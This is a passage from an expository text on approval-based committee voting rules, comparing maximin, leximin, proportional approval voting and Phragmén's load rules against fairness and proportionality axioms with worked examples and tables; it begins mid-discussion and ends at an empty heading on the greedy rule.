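In the same example, {a, b} dominates {a, c} because voter 1 has one approved member either way and voter 2 has two instead of one. A rule satisfies strong Pareto efficiency if it never elects a dominated committee, so maximin fails this property.

Dominated winners can be much worse than this. Suppose the running example, with 66 A voters, 33 B voters and one C voter, had a thirteenth candidate whom nobody approves. With four seats, a committee of this candidate and one candidate from each party would give every voter a score of 1 and would be a maximin co-winner. Replacing the unapproved candidate with a second A candidate would raise the 66 A voters' scores from 1 to 2 without lowering anyone else's.

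Maximin satisfies weak Pareto efficiency, which allows a dominated committee to win only if the committees that dominate it also win. This holds because a dominating committee gives every voter at least as high a score, so its lowest score is at least as high too. A lottery among the co-winners can still select the dominated committee.

Leximin satisfies the strong version. If W dominates W′, then for any score, no more voters are at or below it under W than under W′, so W's sorted list is at least as high at every position. The lists differ because W has the higher total, so W is ahead at the first position where they differ. Every leximin winner is therefore an undominated maximin co-winner, so maximin always has at least one.

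### Groups with separate interests

Suppose a committee sequence has five levels with one seat each. Voter 1 cares only about the first level, where she gives one point to one of the two candidates. Voters 2 and 3 care only about the other four levels. Each of those levels has two candidates, and these voters want different ones. Voter 1 should get her candidate, and the outcome on the other four levels should not depend on her.

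| Levels won by voters 2 and 3 | Ways to do it | Lowest score of voters 2 and 3 | Sorted scores of all three, if voter 1 gets her candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 6 | 2 | 1, 2, 2 |
| 3 and 1, or 1 and 3 | 8 | 1 | 1, 1, 3 |
| 4 and 0, or 0 and 4 | 2 | 0 | 0, 1, 4 |

If voters 2 and 3 voted alone, maximin would elect only the six equal splits. With voter 1 present, the lowest score cannot exceed 1, so maximin also elects the eight splits in which one of voters 2 and 3 wins three levels and the other wins one. Leximin still elects only the equal splits.

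Maximin violates a property here that Böhm and colleagues call "independent groups". Their own counterexample is similar, with three voters sharing the four levels. The property applies to elections that divide into blocks of consecutive levels, where each block has its own group of voters and only that group gives points there. It requires the winners of the whole election to be exactly the combinations of winners from the groups' separate elections. Leximin satisfies the property because the groups' histograms add up. If one group's part of a winning sequence were not a leximin winner in that group's own election, replacing it with a winner would improve the total histogram and leave the other groups' scores unchanged. The same reasoning in reverse shows that any combination of separate winners wins overall. The utilitarian rule also satisfies the property, but the two other tie-breaking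 methods fail it.

The property makes sense only if each level has a fixed number of seats. Voters 2 and 3 cannot gain from taking the seat on the first level, and voter 1 cannot gain from taking theirs. In a single committee, all groups compete for the same seats, even if they approve completely different candidates. With six seats in the running election, leximin gives each party two. If the C voter did not vote, A and B would get three each. The A voters have no separate result to compare this with, because someone would first have to decide how many of the six seats are theirs.

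The nearest equivalent for a single committee concerns voters who are indifferent to the result. A voter who submits a blank ballot scores 0 under every committee, so under maximin the lowest score is always 0 and all committees tie. Under leximin, every histogram gains one voter at score 0, which changes none of the comparisons. With four seats in the running election, one blank ballot would raise the number of maximin co-winners from 288 to all 495, while leximin would still elect the same 96. Organisers can discard blank ballots, but maximin has the same problem if a voter's only approved candidate withdraws after the vote. A voter who approves everyone does not affect the result under either rule, since that voter always has the highest possible score.

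### Copies of a ballot

Maximin ignores how many voters cast the same ballot. Aziz and colleagues formalise this as independence of cloning voters, which requires a rule to elect the same committees when an election is reduced to its core by keeping one voter for each distinct ballot. Every rule that maximises the lowest score satisfies this property, because removing duplicate scores does not change the minimum. The property was Aziz and colleagues' original reason for studying egalitarian rules.

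Leximin fails it. The core of the running election has three voters, one for each party.

| Seats | Maximin co-winners, 100 voters | Maximin co-winners, 3 voters | Leximin co-winners, 100 voters | Leximin co-winners, 3 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 66 | 66 | 16 | 48 |
| 3 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 4 | 288 | 288 | 96 | 288 |
| 5 | 624 | 624 | 144 | 432 |
| 6 | 216 | 216 | 216 | 216 |

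With four seats, the three voters' sorted scores are 1, 1, 2 whichever party gets the extra seat, so leximin can no longer favour A. The reduction only adds ties in this election, but it can change the winner in others. Suppose there is one seat, five voters approve only a, one approves only b, and one approves b and c. Leximin elects a, who has five approvals. The core has one ballot of each kind, so b wins there with two approvals, against one each for a and c. Copying every ballot the same number of times doesn't change leximin's result, because it multiplies every count in the histogram by the same factor.

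Aziz and colleagues note that rules outside their class can also be independent of cloning voters. Applying leximin to the core would give one such rule. It would still be Pareto efficient, but it would lose sub-consistency. Suppose there is one seat, the first group's ballots are {a} and {b}, and the second group's ballots are {a} and {b, c}. Candidate a is a co-winner in both groups, with one approval in each. The joint core has three ballots, {a}, {b} and {b, c}, because the two {a} ballots count as one. Candidate b therefore has two approvals and a has one, so a loses.

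### Majorities and unanimous voters

The fixed-majority property comes from Debord's work on ranked ballots. It requires that if more than half of the voters put the same k candidates in their top k places, in any order, those candidates win. Aziz and colleagues show that no egalitarian committee scoring rule satisfies it, because adding copies of existing voters doesn't change the winners under these rules. If two voters have entirely different top k candidates, adding enough copies of the first creates a majority for one committee, and adding enough copies of the second creates a majority for the other. The property requires different winners in the two cases, but the rule returns the same ones.

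This proof does not apply to leximin, which counts voters, but leximin also fails the approval version of the property. In the running election, 66 of the 100 voters approve exactly the four A candidates. With four seats, AAAA neither wins nor ties under either rule, because it leaves 34 voters with a score of 0. Leximin satisfies the approval version only with one seat, because it then elects the candidate with the most approvals. With ranked ballots and Borda points, leximin can fail the property even with one seat, as in the earlier example where 60 of 100 voters rank a first and b wins.

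Some egalitarian rules satisfy the narrow-top property, a form of unanimity that requires a committee to win if every voter's first choice is a member. Aziz and colleagues find that the egalitarian Chamberlin–Courant rule satisfies it, because such a committee gives everyone the highest possible score. Leximin with the same scores also satisfies it for this reason. The property fails if voters score a committee by how many of its members are in their top k, because another committee may then give every voter at least two such members and beat the one that contains all the first choices.

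### Gaining and losing support

Candidate monotonicity requires that if a candidate c belongs to a winning committee and one voter moves c up by one place, c still belongs to some winning committee, though possibly a different one. Aziz and colleagues prove that all egalitarian committee scoring rules satisfy this, and the same reasoning works for leximin. The move cannot lower any voter's score for a committee that includes c, or raise any voter's score for a committee that leaves c out. The old winning committee therefore still ranks at least as high as every committee without c. The argument also works for approval ballots, where the change is that a voter who did not approve c now does.

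Noncrossing monotonicity requires a winning committee to keep winning when one of its members moves up in a voter's ranking without overtaking another member. All five egalitarian rules that Aziz and colleagues study fail it. Leximin fails the approval version. Suppose there are two seats, voter 1 approves a, and voters 2 and 3 both approve b and c.

| Committee | Scores before | Scores after voter 1 also approves c |
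|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| {a, c} | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1 |
| {b, c} | 0, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 |

Before the change, {a, b} and {a, c} tie under leximin. Afterwards {b, c} wins alone, because voter 1 no longer has a score of 0 with that committee. Candidate c has gained support and keeps a seat, and a loses its seat.

Independence of losers requires that a winning committee W still win if some voters withdraw their approval from candidates outside W. Both rules satisfy this, since the change does not affect any voter's score for W and cannot raise any voter's score for another committee. Minimax approval voting, which minimizes the largest Hamming distance between the committee and any ballot, does not. Suppose there is one seat, voter 1 approves a and c, and voter 2 approves b and d. Every candidate has a largest distance of 3, so all four tie. If voter 1 stops approving c, the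 largest distance falls to 2 for b and d but stays at 3 for a, so a no longer wins even though voter 1 still approves a.

### An extra seat

Lackner and Skowron's book describes a group that buys k items together and then finds it can afford one more. If the rule is committee monotone, the group knows what to buy next. Otherwise, the recommendation for k + 1 items may leave out several items the group already owns. Aziz and colleagues call the version for rules with ties committee-enlargement monotonicity. It requires every winning committee of size k to be contained in some winning committee of size k + 1, and every winning committee of size k + 1 to contain a winning committee of size k.

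All five egalitarian rules fail committee monotonicity. Aziz and colleagues do not find this surprising, because the property suits elections that look for the best individual candidates. A small approval election shows the failure for both maximin and leximin. Two voters approve a and c, two approve b and c, one approves only a, and one approves only b. With one seat, leximin elects c, who has four approvals to three each for a and b. With two seats, both rules elect only {a, b}, the one committee that gives every voter an approved member. Maximin fails the first part of the definition, because c is one of its three tied winners for one seat but belongs to no winning committee of two. Leximin fails both parts, because c is its only winner for one seat.

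Leximin can fail committee monotonicity only when some ballots partly overlap. In the running election, its winning committees grow from A to AB, ABC, AABC and so on, and each can be extended to the next. Maximin fails even in this election, because a committee of two A candidates is among the co-winners for two seats, but every winning committee for three seats has one member from each party.

Choice set convexity is another property for elections about individual merit. Dong and Lederer introduce it with the example of hiring three people for independent jobs. If {1, 2, 3} and {1, 4, 5} are both good enough to win, it seems odd that {1, 2, 4} is not. The property requires that if W and W′ both win, so does every committee that contains all their shared members and no one from outside the two. Maximin and leximin fail it because they evaluate a committee as a whole. In the running election,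 with each party's candidates numbered from 1 to 4, {A1, A2, B1, C1} and {A1, A2, B2, C2} win under both rules. Convexity would then require {A1, A2, B1, B2} to win too, but it loses because it leaves the C voter with no representative.

### One voter against any number

Suppose n voters approve a and b, one voter approves only c, and there are two seats. Electing {a, b} gives n voters a score of 2 and the last voter 0. Electing {a, c} or {b, c} gives everyone a score of 1. Both maximin and leximin elect {a, c} and {b, c} as co-winners, however large n is.

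Proportional approval voting is a Thiele rule that gives a voter 1 point for the first committee member they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. The approval version of the Chamberlin–Courant rule gives 1 point for the first and nothing for any others.

| Rule | Value of {a, b} | Value of {a, c} or {b, c} | When {a, b} wins alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 2n | n + 1 | n is at least 2 |
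| Proportional approval voting | 1.5n | n + 1 | n is at least 3 |
| Approval Chamberlin–Courant | n | n + 1 | never |
| Maximin | lowest score 0 | lowest score 1 | never |
| Leximin | one voter at 0 | no voters at 0 | never |

Maximin and leximin both violate continuity. Dong and Lederer's version of this axiom requires that, for any two electorates, if the first is copied enough times and combined with the second, every winning committee also wins in the first electorate alone. For example, if a single voter approves a and b, both rules elect {a, b}. Once a voter who approves only c joins, neither rule elects {a, b}, however many copies of the first voter there are.

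The approval Chamberlin–Courant rule elects the same committees as maximin and leximin in this example without violating continuity. A voter who approves a and b gives all three committees the same score, since each contains a or b. The voter who approves only c breaks the tie.

Lackner and Skowron call continuity a technical condition that "typically only rules out the use of certain tie-breaking mechanisms". Their example of a rule that fails it is proportional approval voting with ties broken by total approvals. Suppose two voters approve a and b, and one approves c. The committees {a, b} and {a, c} both have 3 points, and {a, b} wins the tie by 4 approvals to 3. However many times this electorate is copied, adding one more voter who approves c puts {a, c} ahead by a single point. That voter matters only because the others are exactly balanced. Leximin's failure of continuity is more than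 a technicality, because under leximin the lone voter prevails even over a group that unanimously prefers {a, b}.

Continuity is also the only condition that separates leximin from the Thiele rules. Dong and Lederer prove that a rule is a Thiele rule if and only if it satisfies anonymity, neutrality, consistency, independence of losers and continuity. They add that without continuity, other rules qualify too, such as a Thiele rule that uses a second Thiele rule to break its ties. Leximin, in the lexicographic form given in abcvoting, extends this to a chain of k Thiele rules, each of which gives a committee one point for every voter who approves at least a set number of its members. Leximin therefore satisfies the other four conditions, while maximin fails both consistency and continuity.

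No fixed set of Thiele points can therefore reproduce leximin for every electorate when there are at least two seats. If a voter's first approved member is worth f(1) points and the second f(2), then {a, b} wins when n × f(2) exceeds f(1). The points given earlier for reproducing leximin with 100 voters and two seats make f(2) equal to 1/200 of f(1). With those points, {a, b} would win a larger election once more than 200 voters approved a and b. With a single seat, leximin is ordinary approval voting, which is continuous.

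No rule can be strongly Pareto efficient and continuous and also guarantee a lone c voter a representative, however many other voters approve a and b. If all n voters approve a and b, strong Pareto efficiency requires {a, b} to be the only winner, because it dominates the other two committees. Continuity then requires that, for large enough n, {a, b} still wins after a lone c voter is added. The approval Chamberlin–Courant rule and leximin both guarantee the lone voter a representative, but the first is not strongly Pareto efficient and the second is not continuous.

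## Coverage and proportional representation of groups

With approval scores, leximin first maximises coverage, the number of voters who approve at least one member. The approval Chamberlin–Courant rule maximises only coverage, so every leximin winner is also a Chamberlin–Courant winner. Leximin uses the higher scores only to choose among committees with equal coverage.

Lackner and Skowron compare rules on an election in which 12 members of an academic society fill four seats on a steering committee:

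| Voters | Approved candidates |
|---|---|
| 3 | a, b |
| 3 | a, c |
| 2 | a, d |
| 1 | b, c, f |
| 1 | e |
| 1 | f |
| 1 | g |

Only {a, e, f, g} gives every voter an approved member, so Chamberlin–Courant, maximin and leximin all elect it. Candidates e and g win with one supporter each, while b and c lose with four each. The committees {a, b, c, d} and {a, b, c, f} tie under the utilitarian rule. Both have a total satisfaction of 18, compared with 12 for {a, e, f, g}, but {a, b, c, d} leaves three voters without an approved member and {a, b, c, f} leaves two.

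The three rules differ in other elections. If several committees cover every voter, Chamberlin–Courant ties them all, while maximin and leximin may elect only some of them. If no committee covers every voter, maximin ties all committees, but Chamberlin–Courant and leximin still maximise coverage. In the running election with two seats, Chamberlin–Courant elects the same 16 AB committees as leximin. With four seats, Chamberlin–Courant ties the same 288 committees as maximin.

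### Leximin in Thiele form

Thiele methods, such as proportional approval voting with its points of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, give a voter f(i) points for the i-th approved member. The cost formula of Böhm and colleagues, in which a voter with score i adds (n + 1)^(Z − i) to a committee's cost, puts leximin in the same form. Raising one voter's score from i − 1 to i lowers the cost by

(n + 1)^(Z − i + 1) − (n + 1)^(Z − i) = n × (n + 1)^(Z − i).

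Dividing the saving for an i-th approved member by the saving for a first, n × (n + 1)^(Z − 1), gives f(i) = 1/(n + 1)^(i − 1). Leximin therefore elects the committee with the most points when a voter's first approved member is worth 1 point, the second 1/(n + 1), the third 1/(n + 1)², and so on.

With these points, a committee that covers more voters always scores higher, because the second and later members of all n voters together add less than the 1 point from one newly covered voter. In the running election with two seats, AB has 99 points, AC has 67, and AA has 66 + 66/101, or about 66.65.

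These points shrink as n grows, whereas a Thiele method must use the same points for every electorate, so leximin is still not one.

### Justified representation

Coverage counts individual voters. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) sets a minimum standard for groups. With n voters and k seats, each seat corresponds to n/k voters. Justified representation requires that whenever at least n/k voters all approve the same candidate, at least one of them approves a member of the committee.

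Every committee with maximum coverage meets this standard. Suppose that W has maximum coverage, but a group of at least n/k voters all approve a candidate c and none of them approves any member of W. For each member of W, count the voters who approve that member and no other member of W. No voter is counted twice, and nobody in the group is counted, so the counts add up to at most n − n/k = (k − 1) × n/k. Their average over the k members is less than n/k, so some member is the only representative of fewer than n/k voters. Replacing that member with c takes a representative from fewer than n/k voters and gives one to at least n/k. This increases coverage, which contradicts the assumption.

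Leximin therefore satisfies justified representation. Aziz and colleagues give the swap argument for proportional approval voting and note that it works for every Thiele method with f(1) = 1 and f(i) at most 1/i. They also show that a method can fail if any f(i) is larger than 1/i. The smallest version of their example for f(2) has 16 voters and four seats. Two parties have six voters and two candidates each, and a third party has four voters and one candidate. Four voters are exactly n/k, so justified representation requires the third party's candidate to win. The utilitarian rule elects the other four candidates, as does any Thiele method for which 6 × f(2) is more than 4. In larger versions with k seats, the big parties have 2(k − 1) voters each and the small one has k, so any f(2) above 1/2 fails when k is large enough.

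Justified representation is a weak requirement. Casey and Elkind (2025), in *Justified Representation*, point out that with one seat it constrains the outcome only if all voters approve the same candidate. They study a stricter version that protects every group of more than n/(k + 1) voters, a threshold that comes from the Droop quota used in ranked-ballot elections. With one seat, if a majority share an approved candidate, this version requires at least one of them to approve the winner. Leximin also satisfies this version, by the same swap argument. Fewer than k × n/(k + 1) voters are outside the group, so some committee member is the only representative of fewer than n/(k + 1) voters.

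If some committee can cover every voter, every maximin winner gives each voter at least one approved member, so justified representation holds. Otherwise all committees tie. In the running election with two seats, n/k is 50, so the 66 A voters are entitled to a representative. But 28 of the tied committees contain no A candidate, and the 16 BC committees among them leave exactly those 66 voters without an approved member. Maximin therefore fails justified representation.

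Minimax approval voting can do worse and elect only committees that violate the axiom. In the two-seat version of an example from Aziz and colleagues, one voter approves x1 and y1, another approves x2 and y2, and two voters approve only z. The supporters of z are half the electorate, so the axiom requires electing z. Any committee with z leaves one of the other two voters without an approved member, and that voter's ballot is at Hamming distance 4 from the committee. The largest distance for {x1, x2} is 3, so the rule rejects z. Leximin elects z and any one of the other candidates, which covers three of the four voters.

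### Several seats for large groups

Two stronger axioms give larger groups a claim to more seats. Both use ℓ-cohesive groups, which consist of at least ℓ × n/k voters who all approve at least ℓ common candidates.

| Axiom | Requirement for every ℓ-cohesive group |
|---|---|
| Justified representation | For ℓ = 1 only: some voter in the group approves at least one member |
| Proportional justified representation | The committee has at least ℓ members whom someone in the group approves |
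| Extended justified representation | Some voter in the group approves at least ℓ members |

Aziz and colleagues defined extended justified representation. In *Proportional Justified Representation*, Sánchez-Fernández, Elkind and colleagues (2016) introduced the property of that name, which is weaker than the extended version but still implies justified representation.

Leximin fails both. Suppose that parties A, B and C have 76, 12 and 12 voters, each party has four candidates, and there are four seats. Each seat corresponds to 25 voters, so the 76 A voters have a claim to three seats. Leximin gives them two:

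| Committee | Score of an A voter | Voters at 0 | Points under proportional approval voting | A gets its three seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AABC | 2 | 0 | 138 | no |
| AAAB | 3 | 12 | 151.3 | yes |
| AAAA | 4 | 24 | 158.3 | yes |

Parties B and C each have fewer than half the voters that one seat represents, but together they fill half the committee. Different tie-breaking could not fix this, because only committees with at least one member from each party cover every voter, and these have at most two members from A. So any rule that covers all voters whenever possible fails proportional justified representation.

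Aziz and colleagues give a more extreme example with three seats, in which 98 voters approve a and b, one approves c and one approves d. Leximin elects c and d with either a or b, but Aziz and colleagues think it would often be more reasonable to elect both a and b.

Proportional approval voting satisfies the extended axiom. With parties of 76, 12 and 12 voters, it elects AAAA because a fourth A member adds 76/4 = 19 points, while a first B member adds only 12. The proof extends the swap argument. Suppose a group of at least ℓ × n/k voters all approve a losing candidate c, and each of them has at most ℓ − 1 approved members. Adding c would give each at least 1/ℓ of a point, or at least n/k points in total. A voter with j approved members would lose 1/j of a point if any one of them left, so the losses from removing each member separately add up to 1 for that voter and at most n for all voters.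 Removing some member therefore loses at most n/k points. If it loses less than n/k, swapping that member for c raises the total.

In the only remaining case, every committee member contributes exactly n/k. By justified representation, some voter in the group approves a committee member. Removing that member lowers the score by n/k, but leaves the voter with at most ℓ − 2 approved members, so the voter gains at least 1/(ℓ − 1) from c. The total gain from adding c therefore exceeds n/k, and the swap again raises the score.

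Aziz and colleagues prove that no other Thiele method with f(1) = 1 satisfies the extended axiom. If f(2) is below 1/2, for example, a group that deserves two seats can lose its second to a group too small to deserve one. With 30 voters and six seats, each seat corresponds to five voters. Suppose ten voters approve the same two candidates, and five groups of four voters each approve their own candidate. Under proportional approval voting, the ten voters' second candidate adds 10/2 = 5 points and each small group's candidate adds 4, so the method elects both of the ten voters' candidates. Leximin elects all five small groups' candidates and one of the ten voters' two.

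A newer, stronger axiom, EJR+, drops the condition that the group must agree on ℓ candidates and requires only that its members share one candidate who was not elected. Casey and Elkind show that proportional approval voting satisfies EJR+ even with the Droop threshold. Leximin fails EJR+ because EJR+ implies extended justified representation, which leximin fails.

### Phragmén's load rules

Lexicographic comparison can produce proportional committees if it is applied to something other than satisfaction. In the 1890s, the Swedish mathematician Lars Edvard Phragmén proposed treating each elected candidate as one unit of load. Voters who approve the candidate share this load in any proportions, and other voters carry none. A committee of k members creates k units of load, so the n voters carry k/n each on average.

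*Phragmén's Voting Methods and Justified Representation* (Brill, Janson and colleagues, 2021) studies a rule called leximax-Phragmén. For each committee, the rule shares the loads among voters so that the highest load is as low as possible, then the second-highest, and so on. It then elects the committee with the lowest loads, compared in the same order. Leximin instead compares voters' benefits, starting with the lowest. A large party can support several members with a small load per voter. In the election with parties of 76, 12 and 12 voters, four A members put a load of 4/76, or about 0.053, on each A voter. A single B member would put 1/12, or about 0.083, on each B voter, so the rule elects AAAA.

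*Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods* (2016) defines max-Phragmén, a simpler version of leximax-Phragmén that minimises only the largest load and has the same weakness as maximin. In an example from Brill and colleagues, two voters approve a, one approves b, one approves c, and there are two seats. Every committee includes b or c, whose only supporter carries a load of 1, so max-Phragmén ties all three committees. One of them, {b, c}, violates justified representation because it leaves a's two supporters, half of the voters, unrepresented. Leximax-Phragmén rejects {b, c} because its sorted loads are 1, 1, 0, 0, while those for {a, b} are 1, 1/2, 1/2, 0.

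In the academic society's election, five committees tie with a largest load of 1/2. Leximax-Phragmén elects only {a, b, c, f}, which also wins under proportional approval voting.

Brill and colleagues prove that leximax-Phragmén satisfies proportional justified representation, again by a swap. Suppose a group with a claim to ℓ members gets at most ℓ − 1. Its voters carry at most ℓ − 1 units of load, but at the average load of k/n they would carry at least ℓ. They have room for one more unit, so some voter outside the group must carry more than the average. Take the outside voter with the highest load, and replace a member who adds to that load with a losing candidate whom the whole group approves. The outside voter's load falls, and nobody's load rises above k/n, so the new committee is better.

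The load rules also satisfy perfect representation, an axiom from Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues. It applies when some committee allows the voters to be split into k equal groups, each with its own committee member whom the whole group approves. A rule must then elect only committees that allow such a split. If a split exists, every voter can carry a load of exactly k/n, and no committee can have a lower maximum load. Brill and colleagues show that a committee with equal loads always allows a split. Their argument uses only the largest load, so it also holds for max-Phragmén.

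Leximin fails perfect representation. Suppose that eight voters fill two seats. Voter 1 approves a, c and d, voters 2 and 3 approve a and c, voter 4 approves a and d, voters 5 to 7 approve b and c, and voter 8 approves b and d. Under {a, b}, each member represents four voters, and every voter has one approved member. Leximin instead elects {c, d} because this committee gives voter 1 two approved members and everyone else one, even though only three voters approve d. Leximax-Phragmén elects {a, b}, with a load of 1/4 for every voter.

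Perfect representation conflicts with extended justified representation, as Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues prove with an example of eight voters and four seats. Four voters each approve a different candidate from c1 to c4. The other four voters also each approve a different one of these, plus e and f. Only {c1, c2, c3, c4} provides perfect representation, and both leximin and leximax-Phragmén elect it. But the last four voters agree on e and f and have a claim to two seats, and none of them has more than one approved member in this committee. Proportional approval voting elects e, f and two of the others, which leaves two voters with no approved member.

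| Rule | Justified representation | Proportional version | Extended version | Perfect representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | no | no | no | no |
| Leximin | yes | no | no | no |
| Approval Chamberlin–Courant | yes | no | no | no |
| Proportional approval voting | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Max-Phragmén | no | no | no | yes |
| Leximax-Phragmén | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Var-Phragmén | yes | no | no | yes |
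| Sequential Phragmén | yes | yes | no | no |

Var-Phragmén minimises the sum of squared loads. Suppose 100 voters elect six candidates, with 67 voters approving a, b, c and d, and groups of 12, 11 and 10 voters approving e, f and g respectively. The 67 voters have a claim to four seats, but var-Phragmén gives them three and elects e, f and g, as does leximin. Sequential Phragmén fills the seats one at a time, each time choosing the candidate who keeps the largest load as small as possible without changing the loads from earlier rounds. Equivalently, voters earn money at the same constant rate, and when a candidate's supporters together have one dollar, they buy that candidate and their balances return to zero.

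When voters split into parties, leximax-Phragmén gives the same result as the D'Hondt method, which many countries use to allocate seats in parliament. D'Hondt gives each seat in turn to the party with the highest value of votes divided by one more than its current number of seats. Proportional approval voting does the same, because this is exactly how many points the party's next member would add. Brill and colleagues also mention a rule that makes the smallest load as large as possible. They set it aside because it minimises the number of unrepresented voters even at the expense of large groups. The table gives the seats for parties A, B and C:

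| Rule | 66, 33 and 1 voters, four seats | 66, 33 and 1 voters, six seats | 76, 12 and 12 voters, four seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum under the proportional axiom | 2, 1, 0 | 3, 1, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Leximin | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 1, 1 |
| Largest possible smallest load | 2, 1, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 1 |
| Proportional approval voting and leximax-Phragmén | 3, 1, 0 | 4, 2, 0 | 4, 0, 0 |

In the running election with four seats, leximin still gives each party the minimum it can claim. With six seats it does not, because it divides the seats equally among the parties. Lackner and colleagues describe proportional approval voting as more majoritarian than leximin because it essentially ignores the only C voter.

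### Diverse representation

Under the proportional axioms, larger groups should get more seats. Chingoma, Grossi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, argue that this is the wrong aim when a selection should show the range of opinion, as in a summary of a public deliberation. For that purpose, they consider basic justified representation the only suitable proportional axiom. Leximin's failure to satisfy the stronger axioms matters much less in such cases.

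But they also criticise coverage because it treats voters as individuals rather than as members of groups. Suppose that 12 voters fill three seats, so a group needs four voters to have a claim to representation. Voters 1 to 4 all approve c, and they are the only group of that size with a shared candidate. Voters 1, 5 and 6 approve x, voters 2, 7 and 8 approve y, voters 3, 9 and 10 approve z, and voters 11 and 12 each approve a candidate of their own. Leximin elects {x, y, z}, which covers nine voters but leaves voter 4 with no approved member. Replacing z with c would cover all four of c's supporters but reduce total coverage to eight voters.

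Semi-strong justified representation, which Aziz and colleagues also defined, requires every voter in such a group to have an approved member. Any committee that covers all voters satisfies it. The example shows that when full coverage is impossible, leximin can fail it even though another committee would satisfy it. Sometimes no committee can satisfy it. Suppose again that 12 voters fill three seats. Each of the candidates a, b, c and d has two voters who approve only that candidate, and the other four voters approve {a, b}, {b, c}, {c, d} and {a, d} respectively. Each candidate's four supporters form such a group, and two of them approve nobody else, so all four candidates would have to win.

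Chingoma and colleagues therefore turn the axiom into a score. Among the candidates with at least n/k supporters, it is the share whose supporters each approve at least one committee member. The committee with the highest score may still violate basic justified representation. Their cohesive Nash rule always satisfies it. For every group of at least n/k voters who approve a common candidate, the rule counts the voters who approve a committee member, and it elects the committee with the highest product of these counts. The elected committee represents at least one voter in every such group, because some committee always does and any committee that doesn't has a product of 0. But the rule ignores voters outside these groups. In the example with x, y and z, all committees that contain c tie, including the one that gives the other two seats to the candidates of voters 11 and 12.

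Chingoma and colleagues also propose distinctive representation, which requires members to represent large groups uniquely. In their experiments on real and synthetic elections, a local version of this axiom performed well on several measures of diversity. They found that a committee with semi-strong justified representation often exists in practice.

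## Other ways to break maximin's ties

Leximin fixes two of maximin's faults, its many ties and its dominated winners. Organisers might fix both more simply by choosing the maximin co-winner with the highest total satisfaction, which is easier to explain to voters than comparing sorted lists. Böhm and colleagues study two rules of this kind for committee sequences, along with a greedy shortcut to leximin, and compare them all on election data.

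### Adding a second criterion

Both rules consider only the sequences that win under maximin. The sum-first rule keeps those with the highest total satisfaction. If several remain, it scores each level by the total points that voters give to the winners on that level, and elects the sequences whose lowest-scoring level has the highest score. The level-first rule applies the same two criteria in the opposite order.

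In the example of the four friends planning three meals, the levels are breakfast, lunch and dinner. Plans 2, 3 and 4 tie for first under maximin, and each tie-breaker chooses a different one.

| Plan | Scores, lowest to highest | Total | Points for breakfast, lunch and dinner | Rule that elects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 3, 8, 8 | 19 | 6, 8, 5 | Utilitarian |
| 2 | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 16 | 3, 8, 5 | Sum-first |
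| 3 | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 14 | 6, 4, 4 | Level-first |
| 4 | 3, 4, 4, 4 | 15 | 3, 8, 4 | Leximin |

Plan 3 is hard to defend because plan 4 dominates it. Plan 3's least popular meal gets four points instead of three, but Ben is one point worse off than under plan 4 and nobody is better off. People can reasonably disagree about plans 2 and 4, since someone who cares about the total once the minimum is secure would choose plan 2.

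A single committee has only one level, and the score of that level is the total satisfaction. The sum-first and level-first rules are then the same rule. In the running election, with 66 A voters, 33 B voters and one C voter, it compares with leximin as follows:

| Seats | Leximin | Maximin, then highest total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | AB | AA |
| 3 | ABC | ABC |
| 4 | AABC | AABC |
| 5 | AABBC | AAABC |
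| 6 | AABBCC | AABBCC |

With five seats, there is a good case for the sum tie-breaker. Each seat corresponds to 20 voters, so the A voters have a proportional claim to three seats, but they get fewer under leximin. With two seats, all 66 committees tie under maximin, so the tie-breaker alone determines the outcome. The rule becomes the utilitarian rule, and 34 voters, rather than just one, get nothing.

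A single blank ballot can cause the same collapse, because it makes all committees tie under maximin. With four seats, the sum tie-breaker then elects AAAA instead of AABC. The 33 B voters lose their only representative, although a group with a shared candidate needs only 101/4, or about 25, voters to have a claim under justified representation. Leximin still elects AABC.

Neither tie-breaker helps against outliers. With four seats and no blank ballot, all 288 maximin co-winners contain a C candidate, so any rule that chooses among them gives a seat to a C candidate even though there is only one C voter.

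### What the tie-breakers leave unrepaired

The sum-first and level-first rules satisfy safe concatenation and safe union because they always elect maximin winners. The sum-first rule is also strongly Pareto efficient. If one committee dominates another, its lowest score is at least as high and its total is higher, so the rule never elects the dominated one. The level-first rule fails this property, as plan 3 shows.

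Both rules fail sub-consistency, which requires a committee that wins in two separate groups to win when the groups vote together. A small election with two seats shows why:

| Voters | Ballots | Winners under maximin, then highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | three approve a and b, one approves c | {a, c}, {b, c} |
| Group 2 | one approves a, one approves c, one approves d | {a, c}, {a, d}, {c, d} |
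| Both groups | all seven ballots | {a, b} |

Both groups elect {a, c}. In the joint election, every pair of candidates leaves some voter without an approved member, so the lowest score is always 0 and the total score decides. Candidate a has four approvals, b has three and c has two, so {a, b} wins. It leaves three voters with no approved member, while {a, c}, which leximin elects, leaves only one.

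The two rules also fail the independent-groups property, which requires that groups caring about different levels get the results they would get alone. An example similar to the one in Böhm and colleagues has five levels with one seat each. Voter 1 cares only about the first level, where she wants x. On each of the other four levels, voter 2 wants a, while voters 3 and 4 want b. Without voter 1, maximin divides the four levels equally between a and b, and everybody scores 2. Voter 1 can never score more than 1, so including her lowers the best possible minimum to 1. Both rules then maximize the total score while keeping that minimum, which gives b three of the four levels. The scores are 1, 1, 3 and 3, whereas the property requires 1, 2, 2 and 2.

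All these failures have the same cause. Under leximin, a voter with the same score under two committees does not affect the comparison between them. Under maximin with a tie-breaker, that voter can fix the minimum for everybody, and the rule then stops protecting the voters just above it. A different tie-breaker would not help if it ignored the order of the remaining scores. Breaking ties by total satisfaction deals reasonably well with maximin's ties and dominated winners, so these problems do not require leximin, but maximin's sensitivity to unaffected voters calls for a rule closer to leximin.

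### The greedy rule

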